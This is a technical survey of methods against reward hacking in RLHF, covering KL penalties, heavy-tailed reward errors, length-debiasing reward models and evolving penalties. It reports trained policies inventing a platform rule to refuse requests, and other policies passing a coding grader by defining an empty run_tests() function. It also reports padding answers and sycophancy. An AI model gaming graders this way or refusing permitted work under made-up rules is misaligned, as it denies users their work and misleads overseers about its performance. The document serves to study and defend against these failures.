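Raising the KL coefficient β is the easiest response to a reward hack because it requires no new data or reward model. But the KL term penalizes the policy for moving towards better answers as much as for moving equally far towards a hack.

In a simple example, the SFT model has two independent habits, each present in 5% of its answers. The reward model adds 1 point for checking the units in a calculation and 2 points for adding needless lists. At β = 1, the optimal policy checks units in 12.5% of answers and adds needless lists to 28%. Raising β to 4 reduces these rates to 6.3% and 8%. The higher penalty removes 87% of the growth in needless lists, which are the hack, and 82% of the growth in unit checks, which are useful.

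The KL penalty is larger for habits that are rarer in the SFT model. Raising a habit from 5% of answers to 50% produces a KL divergence of 0.83, while raising it to 50% from one answer in a million produces 6.2. A higher β therefore works best against hacks that the SFT model almost never produces. But making the habit 50,000 times rarer increased the divergence only about sevenfold, because it grows with the logarithm of rarity.

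### When a tiny KL buys an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues used that slow growth to prove a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) about reward errors with heavy tails, where the chance of an error above some size t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. With such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their answers are no better than the SFT model's.

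For example, suppose that an SFT answer has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t, and that all extreme scores are errors. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the SFT model, raises its average reward by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence is at most 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.14. Only one answer in a trillion scores above a million, but a policy that writes such answers 0.01% of the time gains at least 100 points for a KL of at most 0.003. That is ten times the reward gain for about one-fiftieth of the KL. True quality hardly changes, since 99.99% of the answers are the same as before. Continuing to higher scores and smaller probabilities makes the reward gain arbitrarily large and the KL arbitrarily small, so no value of β rules out such a policy.

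With lighter tails, the policy can no longer gain a lot of reward with little KL. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), each extra point of average reward adds about one point of KL, and a large enough β makes the added penalty exceed the added reward.

Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tailed case. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average reward by at most 0.01. More generally, the gain can't exceed √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.003 allows a gain of at most 0.04. LSC's ceiling at zero cuts off the upper tail in the same way. Ordinary hacks can still persist under a bounded reward when β is small.

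Three of the experiments below used rewards with a fixed range, so heavy tails cannot explain what went wrong in them.

### A learned judge that β did not protect

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the KL penalty when training a model against a learned judge. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, to score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict those scores without writing out any reasoning. The smaller judge's scores closely matched the larger one's on new answers (agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the smaller judge with GRPO, at β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used gpt-oss-120b for the gold reward.

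Every setting ended in reward hacking. Liu and colleagues note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found no measurable gain in gold reward from a KL penalty.

The sweep stops at 0.1, though, and a larger β might have held the hack down with some loss of learning. Standard GRPO also weakens the penalty relative to the reward as training goes on. Once all eight sampled answers to a prompt score close to 9, dividing by their standard deviation makes gaps of a tenth of a point count as much as gaps of several points did earlier, but the KL penalty isn't scaled up to match. A β of 0.1 may therefore restrain the policy much less late in training, when most of the hacking happens.

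The same researchers also changed the judge by training smaller Qwen3 models to reason before scoring, using reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against these judges kept gaining gold reward, but the answers showed that the Llama policy was still hacking the reward. It had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected and still scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, so the scores alone would have made the retrained judge look like a fix.

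### Faulty automatic graders

An automatic grader's errors can be more clear-cut than a reward model's, because the grader accepts particular wrong answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles whose grader had such a flaw. The grader calls `run_tests()`, which the model can define itself. An empty definition runs without error and earns the same 3 points as a correct solution. Before this training, the model never used the trick.

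The researchers compared an ordinary KL penalty with what they call persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), which is also a KL penalty. During training, the model had a system prompt describing it as an expert Python programmer. The ordinary penalty measures drift in the answers the model writes under that prompt. PPR measures drift in the answers the model writes with no system prompt, so it does not directly penalise changes in behaviour under the training prompt. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. The table gives results on 150 held-out puzzles over three training runs. The last two columns are averaged over four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

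| Training | Accuracy, training prompt (%) | Accuracy, four prompts (%) | Hack rate, four prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4 | 44.0 | 50 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 40.3 | 0 |
| GRPO, PPR | 44.2 | 44.2 | under 0.1 |

Both penalties practically eliminated the hack, so this is close to a comparison at matched suppression. PPR kept all of the 4.5 points of accuracy that training had added, while the ordinary penalty kept 0.8 and left the policy within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt. The ordinary penalty gave lower accuracy than leaving the hack in place, although half of the unpenalised policy's answers were cheats.

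The size of the gap is uncertain. Four points on 150 puzzles is six puzzles, and the standard deviations between runs range from about 1 to 4 points. The tuning was also uneven, because Zhao and colleagues varied PPR's weight from 0.01 to 1 but report the ordinary penalty only at 0.05. Even PPR's smallest weight kept hacking at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that explained the loophole and invited the model to use it, and larger weights mainly lowered accuracy. The ordinary penalty might have kept more of the gain at 0.01, if that weight had still suppressed hacking.

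It is also not obvious why PPR stops the hack under the training prompt, where it applies no penalty. The researchers suggest that PPR makes the hack rarer under all prompts, so training seldom samples it and has little chance to reinforce it. Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they taught Qwen3-4B a related coding hack by demonstration, PPR cut it from about 70% to 11% under other prompts but left it at 74% under the training prompt. PPR may therefore fail against a hack that the policy finds early, confining it to the training prompt instead of preventing it.

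In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used a model small enough that they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. The model, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, multiplied single digits on 64 problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. The grader accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

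Their analysis starts from the formula for the optimal policy. The right answer and the accepted wrong one earn the same reward, so both get the same multiplier, e^(1/β), and their ratio stays as it was in the starting model at every β. A weaker penalty reduces the number of rejected answers but cannot improve the mix of accepted ones. With 13% of accepted answers wrong at the start, accuracy at the optimum can't exceed about 87%, however small β is.

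Actual training without a penalty did much better than that. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, accuracy reached 97.8% and wrong answers fell to about 2.5% of accepted answers. Each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, and every rejection made the model a little less likely to give it on any problem, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Raising β to 0.3 made the KL penalty preserve the hack. Accuracy fell to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs, and the share of wrong answers went back to its starting level.

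The effect reverses when every problem accepts the same wrong answer. None of them trains the model away from it, and training with GRPO raised its share of accepted answers by 66 percentage points. Staying near the starting model would help in this case. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. A model this small, with deliberately planted flaws, can show that both cases exist but not how common each is in large language models.

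### Resetting the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Other methods try to separate safe changes to the policy from unsafe ones. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward and towards flat regions, where a small change to the policy's weights barely lowers the reward.

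Their argument assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, so a proxy that gives two nearly identical answers very different scores must be wrong about the gap. If their true scores differ by at most 0.2 and the proxy's scores differ by more than 3, the proxy predicts that one answer wins over 95% of the time, when the real figure is at most 55%. The researchers prove that the reward model's average error on the policy's answers grows with the share of such pairs among them. They also link sharp peaks to these pairs, but that proof is for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, which language models don't do.

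Reference resets are the indirect version of the method. The developer periodically replaces the SFT model in the KL penalty with the current policy and continues training. At the optimum, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of e^(r/β), so i stages are equivalent to a single run with β/i. In practice, resets did more than weaken the penalty. When the researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, resets reached a higher gold reward than any value of β did without them. After the proxy reward had levelled off within each stage, the policy kept drifting towards flatter regions, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Resets raised the summarisation win rate from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, from 69% to 76% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made no real difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5%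 without resets, 82.0% with them).

Gradient regularisation is the direct version. It maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ the strength of the penalty. A long gradient means that the reward is still changing steeply. To estimate the new term, the algorithm computes the gradient, nudges the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds. The SFT model doesn't appear in the formula, so the policy can go as far as it likes.

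Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models and searched for the best strength of each. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1-nano both labelled the preference pairs and judged the results. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they used either an exact check of the answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting, or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded each answer with access to the true solution.

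| Training reward, and test | Policy size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm win rate (%) | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Same | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Same | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Exact check, GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
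| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| Language-model grader, GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation came first in every row. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times, starting from supervised fine-tuning, which produced three reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularisation clearly outperformed both the KL penalty and resets when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. This pattern would be expected if gradient regularisation works by avoiding the reward model's errors, though the evidence comes from only three reward models.

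The researchers acknowledge that the reward can also be wrong in flat regions, where the method would miss the error. Length bias may be an example. If each extra sentence adds a little to the score, the reward rises gently as answers get longer, with no sharp peak to avoid. The hack they describe with the language-model grader, where the policy filled its answers with stray brackets and HTML tags, is closer to the sharp errors in their argument.

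### Discounting answers whose reward sign is fragile

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that judges each answer by how easily the reward model could have been wrong about it. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the sign of the advantage decides whether training makes that answer more or less likely. SignCert-PO measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

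A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its features h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them with weights w. If h̄ is the average of the features in the group, the advantage is A = w · (h − h̄), and the smallest change to w that can flip its sign has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives Δ = ‖w‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and the answer's departure from the average. The length of that departure cancels out, so an answer can be very unusual and still count as reliable if it differs from the others mainly in the direction the reward model rewards.

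SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. For an answer above the average, this subtracts ε · ‖h − h̄‖ from its advantage. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 1.0 and features 2 units from the average, while another has an advantage of 1.2 and features 10 units from the average. At ε = 0.05, the adjusted advantages are 0.9 and 0.7, so the second answer now ranks below the first. At ε = 0.2, they are 0.6 and −0.8, so training makes the second answer less likely. An order-preserving transformation such as LSC could not produce either change, because it uses only the score, while SignCert-PO also uses the reward model's features.

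Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm with Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies. Two of the competing methods change the reward side. One uses an ensemble of reward models, and the other adds a regularising term to reward-model training. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate under a gold reward model in most settings, and it needed only the existing reward model. This is some evidence that a policy-side fix can match or beat retraining the reward model, but the gold measure is again a learned score. The paper also shares three authors with the work on gradient regularisation, so the two are not fully independent support for steering by direction.

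The formula for Δ suggests that SignCert-PO would fail when the reward model has firmly learned a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Padding would then probably move the features close to the direction of w, so the hack would have a large Δ and pass as reliable. The method guards against scores that rest on weak evidence in the reward model, but correcting a strong, consistent bias still requires ranking the answers differently.

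### Why the experiments disagree about KL

Much of the disagreement comes from what happens without the penalty. In the GSM8K runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the KL penalty made almost no difference under the exact check, where there was little to exploit. Under the language-model grader, the policy collapsed to 1.9% accuracy without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it, still far below the 72% it reached with a sound reward. The smaller policy lost 8 points to the penalty under the exact check and gained 3.5 under the grader. The same kind of penalty can therefore reduce capability or preserve it, depending on how much damage the hack would otherwise do.

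How a hack begins also matters. The coding trick is all or nothing, and the untrained model never used it. A policy that stays near its starting point may never try it in a short run, and Zhao and colleagues trained for only 200 updates. At the optimum, β = 0.05 would offer little protection, because a reward gap of one point multiplies an answer's odds by e^20, or about 500 million. The penalty therefore probably worked by keeping the policy from discovering the trick. When a learned judge scores answers on a continuous scale, slightly more exploitative answers already earn slightly more, so the policy can learn the hack gradually. Liu and colleagues trained against such a judge for up to 1,200 steps, which left far more time for a weak pressure to add up.

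Stopping rules widen the gap because a KL penalty that only delays a hack looks useful when a run is stopped early, but not at the end of a long run. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate during training.

Values of β are hard to compare across experiments because the scale of the rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the number of updates all change how strongly a given β constrains the policy. A β of 0.1 failed with a judge that scores from 0 to 9, while a β of 0.05 was enough to cancel most of the learning on the coding puzzles.

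## Length exploitation: a separate length head against penalties and clipping

Length is the best-studied reward hack, partly because it is easy to count. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model and clearly favoured the longer ones. Developers can penalise the policy for each token, clip the score or raise β, or they can instead train a reward model that ignores length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *ODIN* and, unusually, searched more widely for good policy-side settings than for good settings of their own method.

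### Two heads on shared features

An ordinary reward model computes its score from an answer's features in a single final layer, called a head. ODIN has two heads that read the same features. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two:

L_rank = −log σ(r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected)).

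A second loss moves the effect of length into the length head. If n is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a training batch, it is

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, n)| − ρ(r_L, n).

Its minimum is −1, reached when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The last term, |w_Q · w_L|, is zero when the weights of the two heads are perpendicular, so that the heads use different directions in the features. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy much of this objective without learning anything about quality, so ODIN normalises the weights of both heads. Chen and colleagues gave both extra losses a weight of 1. They discarded the length head before reinforcement learning and trained the policy on r_Q alone.

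The length head, r_L, works like a control variable in a regression. Human labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. If r_L accounts for that tendency, r_Q can fit the remaining choices based on content.

On the test pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.451 for an ordinary reward model to −0.03 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one.

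These accuracies imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. So a reward model's scores can have zero correlation with length across a batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of this preference may be justified, since longer answers are often better and a reward model can be more consistent than human labellers.

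Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. ODIN's length loss compares answers across many prompts, whereas the policy chooses between answers to one prompt.

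### The policy-side rivals

The policy and both reward models started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. Chen and colleagues trained the reward models on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by humans, and used 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. They ran PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no critic. ReMax compares each answer's score with the score of the policy's greedy answer, which is generated by choosing the most likely token at every step.

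*ODIN* searched 324 combinations of PPO settings: three learning rates, three limits on the size of a policy update, four values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02, three reward-clipping settings (none, ±2 and ±4) and three sample batch sizes. Some runs at the smallest β never finished. The length penalty subtracted a fixed amount α per token, with four values of α for PPO and six for ReMax.

GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. The win score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / (number of prompts), so 50 means equal wins and losses.

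Raising β limited the growth in length, but it pulled the policy toward the SFT model and lowered the win score. Smaller policy updates raised the win score at a given length by about 2.5 points, though the pattern was irregular with reward clipping. Reward clipping helped at some thresholds, but a limit of ±1 kept ReMax from learning to write higher-scoring answers. Training on older samples, which Chen and colleagues had expected to reduce hacking, made long answers more likely.

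The length penalty also improved results, but less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear penalty can remove only a linear relationship between score and length.

The penalties may also have been too small. The largest α, 0.001, subtracts 0.1 points for 100 extra tokens. If scores had a standard deviation of 1 and lengths a standard deviation of 150 tokens (both guesses), a correlation of 0.45 would mean that 100 extra tokens came with 0.3 more points on average, three times the penalty.

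### Quality at equal length

Chen and colleagues plotted checkpoints by average answer length and win score, then compared the highest win score that each method reached at each length. This quality-against-length front comes close to a comparison at matched suppression. If two policies both average 245 tokens, they have lengthened their answers equally, and a judge's bias towards long answers gives neither much advantage. The match is imperfect because policies with the same average can distribute length differently. One could pad simple answers and cut difficult ones short, while another does the opposite.

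With both algorithms, ODIN's front had the higher win score at every length from 210 tokens upward. Vicuna's responses averaged 220 tokens. The rival fronts pooled runs with and without clipping and penalties, which gave them more chances to include a lucky result, so a larger search cannot explain ODIN's lead. A single win score has a standard error of about 5 points if 30% of comparisons are ties, so the consistent lead along the front is better evidence than a comparison of any two checkpoints.

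Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with length-penalty policies whose responses were about the same length, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. The margin was largest at 260 tokens, where responses under the length penalty had grown the most.

Skills outside the training task hardly changed. The table compares ODIN with the ordinary reward model at three average lengths. BBH tests difficult reasoning, DROP tests reading comprehension, MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions.

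| Reward model | Average length | BBH | DROP | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 220 | 36.92 | 29.02 | 49.81 | 32.68 |
| ODIN | 230 | 37.07 | 29.05 | 49.86 | 34.64 |
| Ordinary | 230 | 36.94 | 28.70 | 49.85 | 33.90 |
| ODIN | 245 | 37.09 | 29.10 | 49.83 | 34.67 |
| Ordinary | 245 | 36.70 | 28.91 | 49.74 | 33.89 |
| ODIN | 260 | 37.10 | 28.94 | 49.87 | 34.63 |
| Ordinary | 260 | 37.55 | 28.27 | 49.96 | 33.66 |

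ODIN was 0.7 to 1.0 points ahead of the ordinary reward model on TruthfulQA, but behind it on BBH and MMLU at 260 tokens. Neither reward model noticeably damaged general skills, though ODIN better preserved the judged quality of open-ended answers.

### Why ODIN failed on another model

The 2024 result in ODIN's favor comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. When Fu and colleagues later trained Gemma2-2B with ODIN on a different preference dataset, the policy won none of its comparisons with the SFT model. Its answers were about four times as long as the SFT model's, compared with about twice as long for PPO on the raw reward.

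The hack was much milder in the first experiment, where the policies on Chen and colleagues' main plot averaged between about 200 and 280 tokens and PPO answers could not exceed 512. On Gemma2-2B, PPO with the raw reward also collapsed, which made that experiment a much harder test of ODIN.

The two experiments also selected their results differently. Chen and colleagues evaluated up to three checkpoints per run and compared the best ones, which shows what a method can achieve after a search. A setting in which ODIN collapsed would not have lowered its front. Fu and colleagues judged a single setting at the checkpoint reached after one epoch, which shows what a developer might get without a search. ODIN's normalised heads may also have needed a different β.

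Another limitation of ODIN is that it removes the reward for length without penalizing length. If the policy finds another flaw that happens to involve long text, such as repetition, nothing stops the answers from growing. The quality head was trained to ignore length on ordinary answers, and it may score text several times longer quite differently. An explicit length penalty lowers the reward for every extra token, however strange the answer becomes.

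Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove in an idealised setting that the starting policy alone can determine whether a correction works. They hold the reward model and the correction fixed and compare four starting policies. Training improves the answers from two of them, but one of the two also picks up a new bias. Answers from the other two get worse, one because the policy exploits a different bias and the other because the correction goes too far. Any test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases.

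Accuracy on preference pairs is therefore not enough to show that a retrained reward model will work with a new policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies from different model families. Their proof also covers penalties, so the same caution applies there.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias toward long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., ICML 2026) checked the results in five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench2, a standard reward-model benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

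For each school maths problem in GSM8K, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

They then removed the length bias without retraining. They took the features that the reward model computes for verbose and for concise correct answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction p, scaled to length 1, represents verbosity. Before the head computes the score, they remove the part of the features h that lies along p:

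h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the head is a single linear layer with weights w, this is the same as replacing w with w − (w · p) p, which is perpendicular to p. The edit gives an existing reward model the property that ODIN's last loss term encourages during training. It can also change how the model ranks answers. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer, in percent.

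| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The older model had the familiar bias toward long answers. Length accounted for its 83.7% on verbose answers, since it did no better than chance on concise ones. The four newer models had the opposite bias, ranking an incorrect answer above a correct one more often when the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old bias overcorrected it. The edit closed most of the gap in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

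The edit slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with losses of 1.9 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 2.2 for DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their margin was 5 points, which is lenient given that the five best models on the leaderboard are all within about 5 points of each other.

Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model; no policy was trained on the edited reward models. The edit raised mean accuracy on new GSM8K problems from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models hardly changed. On open-ended prompts, a length-adjusted judge preferred the edited model's choices to the original's for four of the five reward models, but the edited AllenAI-Llama-8B won only 46.2% of comparisons. The edit therefore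 helps a reward model with a strong length bias, but does little for a policy if the bias is already weak.

The same tests included a policy-side rival, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which treats the score as true quality plus a term that depends only on length, then estimates that term and subtracts it. This is in effect a length penalty with a fitted shape. It cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, where the choice is made, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.04 after the edit. The four-answer example also kept its correlation within the prompt after the correlation across prompts was removed. Mean GSM8K accuracy fell to 61.2%, with a drop of 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

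*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a similar correction that adjusts individual neurons for five types of bias at once. Its tuning was the reverse of *ODIN*'s, because it searched 16,807 configurations for the new method but used one fixed coefficient for the length penalty it was compared with. Beating that penalty would be weak evidence that the method beats a well-tuned one.

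### Biases that one direction cannot remove

Removing a single direction also worked for a bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the edit restored nearly all of it. For the bias toward answers in a particular position in a list, the edit brought significant improvements for some models but not others.

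Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction often suppressed useful agreement too. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the BigBench questions, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model had got wrong.

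The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations that averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one pairing. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple global correction cannot fix this bias because style is entangled with content. Correcting either bias probably requires new preference data or a different training objective, which is more work than removing one direction.

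### When extra length is useful

Longer answers are sometimes better, which complicates all these fixes. Suppose 100 extra words of explanation add *a* points of real quality and bias in the preference data adds another *b* points, so the reward model is trained to give them *a* + *b*. Leaving the score alone overvalues the extra words by *b*, while removing the whole effect of length undervalues them by *a*. Complete removal therefore helps only if the bias is larger than the real benefit. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, it increases the error from 0.3 to 0.5.

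A developer can estimate only the sum of a and b from preference pairs. The developer could subtract just b with a well-chosen penalty, or weaken ODIN's length loss, but finding the right strength for either requires a measure of quality that does not share the bias.

Lamparth and colleagues found that an excessive length penalty can reduce factual accuracy. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and four seeds for each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less accurately whether its answers were right. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, one of the four benchmarks in *ODIN*, so a developer who relied on it would have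 missed the loss.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Length can also correlate with sycophancy. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training runs.

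Without the penalty, the policy kept the original model's TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model undervalued verbose maths answers. The experiment therefore shows the harm of penalising length when there may have been little padding to remove. A penalty could still be worthwhile where answers get longer without getting better.

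## Penalties for discovered behaviours against retraining on them

A length penalty only helps developers who already know that length is the problem. Many hacks, such as a stock opening phrase or a theme that the policy works into every story, become visible only after training has started. Developers can then penalise each behaviour as it appears, or build preference pairs from the answers that show it and retrain the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried both methods with the same list of behaviours.

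### How Dynalize finds hacks and penalises them

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in answers that scored above the average for their prompt, because training makes those answers more likely. It can add only one penalty at a time, and only for a flaw it finds in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new answer against the current list of penalties. Dynalize removes a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

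The reward for answer y to prompt x at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y),

where r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum runs over the penalties on the list at that step, and h_j is 1 if the answer shows behaviour j and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" and asks two questions at once scores 1.4, and a plainer reply to the same patient scores 1.0. Penalties totalling 1.0 for the two habits would lower the first reply's reward to 0.4, ranking it below the plainer one. An order-preserving transformation of the reward could not reverse the ranking in this way.

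Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 0.5 points higher than another has a 62% chance of being preferred, so one 0.5-point penalty reverses any preference weaker than that. Four penalties together reverse preferences of up to 88%. Some behaviours are penalised more than Baldo and colleagues intended. They check new penalties for overlap, but the counselling list still ended up with five entries about over-explaining why a symptom matters or how a technique works. When several of these are active, one long explanation can lose well over half a point.

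The timing of a penalty also matters, because the training algorithm is a form of GRPO. If all 16 answers to a prompt open with "Okay", they all lose 0.5, the group average also falls by 0.5, and the penalty has no effect. This almost never happens when 60% of answers have the habit. At 99%, it would happen in about 85% of groups if the answers are independent. A penalty can therefore do little about a hack that already appears in practically every answer.

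### Scores with and without penalties

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model is trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy writes short stories, and the reward model is trained on human preferences between stories.

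Two outside benchmarks measured quality. MindEval simulates 10-turn conversations with 50 patients, and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores 96 stories from 0 to 100. In the table, the peak is the best checkpoint's score, the final score is from step 200, and the proxy reward is the reward model's average score late in training.

| Task and training | Peak | Final | Proxy reward |
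|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The penalties lowered the proxy reward slightly but improved quality on both tasks. They reduced the decline in quality after the peak from 0.32 to 0.12 on MindEval and from 4.1 to 1.6 on EQ-Bench.

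Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have recovered much of the difference. In counselling, penalties raised the final score by 0.43, and early stopping would have gained 0.32 of that, though a developer would need a trustworthy outside benchmark to find the peak. On both tasks, the penalised policy's final score was still above the ordinary policy's peak, so the penalties helped more than early stopping would have.

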